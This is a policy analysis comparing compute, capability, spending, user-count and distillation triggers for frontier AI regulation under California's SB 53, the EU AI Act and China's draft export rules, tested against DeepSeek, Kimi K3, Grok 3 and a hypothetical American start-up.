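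If the final rules resemble the draft, Chinese developers will find it easier to sell access to their largest models than to hand over the parameters. A developer would need a licence before an American cloud company could host a new restricted model ahead of its open release. Chinese companies would then operate more like OpenAI and Anthropic, more often serving foreign customers directly. That would make it easier for foreign regulators to identify the responsible company.

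### How the Chinese duties compare

The Chinese duties overlap with the American and European ones mainly in their concern about cyberattacks. The draft works mainly by controlling what leaves China. SB 53 requires developers to tell the public and the state how they manage dangerous abilities, and the EU requires them to test for such abilities and reduce the risks. China's domestic security assessments also examine models, but the criterion Brookings mentions is influence on public opinion.

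Anyone who complains that regulation holds back only American companies has to account for China's own rules. A Chinese developer may have to register its algorithm, moderate content and obtain an export licence, even if its training compute is far below every foreign threshold. No published comparison shows whether this costs more than complying with SB 53.

These rules are a poor substitute for the American and European safety duties. The export draft does not require a licence when foreign users use a restricted model through an app or API, however capable the model is. If Alibaba trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and served it to Californians from data centres in China, it would not need a Chinese export licence for that service but would have to publish a safety framework under SB 53.

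## Triggers that do not rest on compute alone

China's draft export rules can cover a model because of its parameter count or ranking, regardless of how much compute its training took. American and European lawmakers could move their thresholds or add other tests. To see whether that would end the unequal treatment, we can apply each option to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Grok 3 and an imaginary American start-up. The start-up has trained one model, which took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and is about as capable as V3. It spends $60 million a year on AI research and has few customers.

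### The California report

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sorts triggers into four kinds and gives a precedent for each from another field of law. After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for advice on governing AI, and the report is their working group's answer.

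| Kind of trigger | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US workplace rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| Cost | Cost of the computing used in training | The Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of a pollutant |
| Model | Score on finding flaws in software | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million |
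| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

They argue that the choice of trigger should depend on the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups can exempt small companies, while one meant to prevent the misuse of dangerous abilities should use test results.

They also ask when anyone can first know the quantity, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute can be known early, but outsiders may need access to the data centre to verify it. The report cites an earlier New York AI policy as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

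Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone". Better methods quickly make any fixed threshold out of date, and compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. Developers are also shifting computation from training to generating answers, and distillation and synthetic data make training compute harder to count. If lawmakers use compute at all, Bommasani and colleagues prefer it as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply, the role Heim and Koessler gave it. They also say lawmakers should provide a way to replace compute as the measure, as well as a way to change the threshold.

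A draft of the report drew more than 60 responses. Some called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but every response that discussed the thresholds acknowledged that they have serious flaws. Three months after the final report, California's legislature still chose a compute threshold for SB 53, combined with a revenue test.

### A lower or higher threshold

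A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, low enough to cover V3, would also cover V4-Pro, K3, Grok 3 and the small American start-up. This would end the unequal treatment of these models but burden the start-up.

California could take the milder step of adopting Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. K3 would then very probably count as a frontier model, and V4-Pro probably would too, while V3 and the start-up's model would stay exempt. Most of the newly covered models would be American, though. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, 26 came from American developers, four from Chinese ones, two from France's Mistral and one from Saudi Aramco. Only two, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP.

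A lower number would not stay right for long either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. A threshold meant to follow the capability that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would by late 2026 have to be somewhere between these values:

10^25 ÷ 1.8^3 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP

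10^25 ÷ 5.3^3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The lower value is below 10^23 FLOP, where the European Commission's definition of a general-purpose model begins. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, so at the fast rate a regulator would have to supervise hundreds of models to keep covering the same level of capability.

Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would release V4-Pro and K3, but not Grok 3, from the presumption of systemic risk. Europe would then have the same imbalance as California. A threshold of 10^27 would treat the companies equally by exempting all five models from the duties.

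Lawmakers could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its compute. This would limit the regulator's work, since in Epoch AI's median projection only 11 notable models released in 2030 are within a factor of ten of the largest run. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 3 exceeds this, but no known Chinese model does. Because the threshold would rise with American spending, it would exempt Chinese developers for as long as they have fewer chips.

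### What happens if the number stays fixed

To project how many models will pass a fixed threshold, Epoch AI first estimated the compute of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. It then assumed that smaller runs would be spread below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010, and drew the expected number of models from that distribution. The results for 10^26 FLOP differ widely with the assumptions:

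| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | about 80 | 528 |

Another 2025 forecast, also based on Epoch's data, projects 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch's median scenario reaches 80 models above 10^26 about a year earlier. An increase from 33 models in mid-2025 to 165 would mean about three new models a month. The Commission would have to process a notification for each one, and sometimes a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk.

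Public counts cannot yet show whether these forecasts are right. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025. Its other data have since added Grok 4, bringing the number of models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP to three, though one of those estimates is speculative. Even under the conservative scenario, there would be about ten by the start of 2027. The size of the largest training run may have grown more slowly than the 4.6-fold a year assumed in Epoch's median scenario, or developers may not have published enough information to estimate their models' training compute.

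The projections could also be too low for legal purposes. They include only notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used or otherwise important, and they count V3 and R1 as one model. The undercount grows as the largest training runs move further above a threshold.

A growing number of models matters less under SB 53 than in Europe, because some of the Californian law's requirements apply once per company. A developer with ten frontier models can publish a single framework, although it must still produce a report for each new model.

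### Europe's unrevised threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. DeepSeek prompted an early discussion of whether an update was needed. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis from the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes comments that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier made in spring 2025. He said that many models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He also said that the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks should supplement it.

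The Commission should raise the threshold if too many models are above it, but lower it if strong models are below it. No single number solves both of the problems he observed, which is a good argument for the benchmarks he mentioned.

Out-Law thought a higher threshold would suit the politics of the time. Mario Draghi had criticised the rules for general-purpose models in his report on European competitiveness, US vice-president JD Vance had called Europe's approach paralysing, and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape. A lower threshold would have accounted for DeepSeek's methods and their likely spread to other companies. Whatever the threshold, Out-Law considered it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating an app as widely used as DeepSeek's.

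The Commission kept 10^25 in its guidelines that year, while its Joint Research Centre studied how to classify models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi, who covers EU technology policy for the news service MLex, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable for companies.

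The number was still the same when enforcement began in August 2026, and the Commission is not publicly known to have changed it or designated a model since. It has added ways to learn about models. The AI Office appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser and opened a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times. An employee could use the tool to report a training run that outsiders cannot measure. The office also set up a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, defended the Act's ability to keep pace and pointed to the advice of its scientific panel, Arab 48 reported.

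### Capability tests

A capability trigger applies duties to any model that reaches a set capability score, regardless of its training compute. It responds most directly to critics of compute thresholds because it treats equally capable models the same. The EU's power to designate models is already a version of this trigger.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the updated V3 scored 136.5 and Grok 3 scored 138.7. If a law set its threshold at 145, about the level that several Chinese models reached in late 2025, V3, Grok 3 and the start-up's model would all be exempt. K3, with an unofficial score of 155.5, would be subject to the law's duties. V4-Pro probably would be too, because the US government found it about as capable as GPT-5, which scored 150. The duties would then apply to the two Chinese models but not to Grok 3, which was trained with at least 15 times as much compute.

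The exact position of the line would still cause disputes. With the line at 138, Grok 3 would be covered and V3 would not, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. A developer could also try to stay below the line by withholding a prompt that improves its model's scores, like the one Z.ai supplied for GLM-5.2.

Bommasani and colleagues call triggers based on risk tests promising but ask which tests are trustworthy enough. They suggest learning from pre-release testing by the American and British government institutes, and from the danger levels that companies define in their own safety frameworks. Unlike SB 53's duties, which begin when training does, a capability trigger cannot by itself require precautions during training, because a developer has final results only afterward.

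Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a stronger objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one. This would do particular harm now, because the public depends on the companies' own research to learn what their models can do. They also think researchers disagree too much about which behaviours are dangerous, and how to measure them, for a law's whole application to depend on the answer.

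The objection that companies have an incentive to avoid testing is weaker for open-weight models, which government institutes can download and test themselves. Companies also want to advertise high scores in mathematics and coding. They have no such reason to publish high scores on making weapons or breaking into networks, so for closed models the incentive to avoid those tests remains.

### The developer's size or spending

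Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models, in a paper they wrote before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could count only spending on computing or combine several conditions.

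One argument against relying on compute alone is that it has become a poor guide to capability. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which performs better when given more time to process a question, and the smaller o1-mini. The smaller model beat many leading models in mathematics and coding, yet it was almost certainly below the bill's compute threshold. Another argument is that a compute law has to settle how to count training compute. It must decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether all use counts as training if a model keeps learning while people use it. States could decide these questions differently, so one state might regulate a model that its neighbour doesn't.

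They also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign power steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together could be as dangerous as one large model. American law regulates many banks and insurers as companies partly because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. The law can approve a drug as a product because, once made, it seldom becomes more dangerous through its manufacturer's later actions.

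A spending trigger would close one gap that benefits American companies. OpenAI would be accountable for all its practices, including those for small models such as gpt-oss-120b, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as new.

Triggers based on a company's size or AI spending would do little about Chinese start-ups. Bommasani and colleagues call general triggers based on company size undesirable because they could miss small companies such as DeepSeek. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are also small by measures such as headcount, while a huge company in another industry could be covered even if it is only trying out AI. This criticism is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, which counts only spending on general AI, but DeepSeek would probably not meet that one either.

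No public figures show what DeepSeek or Moonshot spends on research. We can estimate it roughly by pricing their final training runs at V3's cost per operation and assuming that these runs take 10 to 23 per cent of research computing, as they do at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax.

| Model | Cost of final run | Implied spending on research computing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $16 million | $70 million to $170 million |
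| Kimi K3, if trained on 33 trillion tokens | $35 million | $155 million to $365 million |
| Grok 3 | $780 million | $3.5 billion to $8.1 billion |

Salaries and other models would add to these sums, but DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to spend several times the amounts shown to reach $1 billion. A trigger of $100 million would cover Z.ai and MiniMax, probably Moonshot and perhaps DeepSeek, but not the imaginary start-up. It would also cover medium-sized American companies that spend far less than OpenAI.

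Enforcement would also be harder in China. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to split their spending among subsidiaries to avoid regulation, but argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat such groups as one company. Doing so requires access to the companies' accounts, which would be harder to get for DeepSeek because, unlike Z.ai and MiniMax, it is not publicly listed.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would miss dangerous models from companies behind the leaders if dangerous abilities became widespread, and they say they have no very good answer to this. They argue that strict rules on possessing and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they favour large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. They defend the spending trigger as a way to direct the government's few experts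 to the companies where new dangers are likely to appear first. The California report's warning about DeepSeek matters more if the law is meant to put safeguards on every model that can do serious harm.

### The number of users

A trigger based on users would apply duties to models that many people or companies depend on. Bommasani and colleagues consider this suitable for harms that grow with use, and note that the type of use, such as hiring or health care, also matters. The AI Act's designation criteria already include reach, and mention 10,000 registered business users in the EU. An attacker who finds a way to manipulate a model can do wide damage if thousands of companies have built it into their software, even if the model has no unusual abilities.

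Neither compute nor nationality would matter. V3 could qualify because DeepSeek's app is popular, and Grok 3 could qualify through xAI's services. The start-up would be exempt until its product succeeded. Public figures are not enough to tell whether V4-Pro or K3 would qualify.

Open-weight models are the main difficulty for a trigger based on user numbers. People who download V4-Pro do not register with DeepSeek, and an American cloud company that hosts it does not have to tell DeepSeek how many customers it has. Bommasani and colleagues therefore think regulators may need other ways to monitor the market. A developer that releases its weights could have far more users than a closed competitor and report fewer. User numbers are also unknown until after release, so they cannot be used to require tests beforehand.

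### A clause for distilled models

Lawmakers could also revive the distilled-model clause from the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act. It would address the suspicion that Chinese companies use distillation to obtain the abilities of American models for much less than those abilities cost to develop.

A clause covering models distilled from frontier models might still miss the best-known case, DeepSeek's alleged distillation of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If GPT-4o was the teacher, a clause tied to a 10^26 threshold would not cover the student, because GPT-4o itself falls below that threshold. A clause tied to Europe's 10^25 threshold would cover DeepSeek's V3 if someone proved the distillation.

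Whether the clause covers V4-Pro and K3 depends on evidence of distillation, which is inconclusive. An American start-up that openly trains on a frontier model's outputs under a licence would be much easier to identify. The clause could therefore burden that start-up while missing the foreign competitors it was meant to cover.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how far the connection extends. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a covered model that produces a better model design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. They ask whether the new model should be covered, and how to treat later models that it helps design. Distillation raises the same question when a student model is used as the teacher for another model.

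### The triggers compared

The table shows which models would have duties under each trigger. It ignores SB 53's revenue test and the Commission's power to designate models.

| Trigger | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | Grok 3 | American start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU now) | No | Probably | Very probably | Yes | No |
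| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York now) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 10^27 FLOP | No | No | No | No | No |
| A tenth of the largest known run | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Capability score of 145 | No | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| $1 billion a year on AI research | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Large number of users | Possibly | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly | No |
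| 10^26 FLOP, or distilled from such a model | Probably not | Only with proof | Only with proof | Yes | Only if it distils such a model |

Only a capability test covers the strongest Chinese models here without also covering the start-up or older models that are no longer near the frontier. Its results come late, so it would work better as an addition to the compute threshold than as a replacement. Developers would have duties from the start for large training runs, and a regulator could extend those duties to a model trained with less compute once tests showed it was capable enough.

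The EU has the legal basis for this combination but has not yet specified the benchmarks. California would have to amend its law, SB 53, which provides for a review of its definitions from January 2027. The state can then consider whether a model such as K3 should count as a frontier model despite having used less than a third of the required compute.
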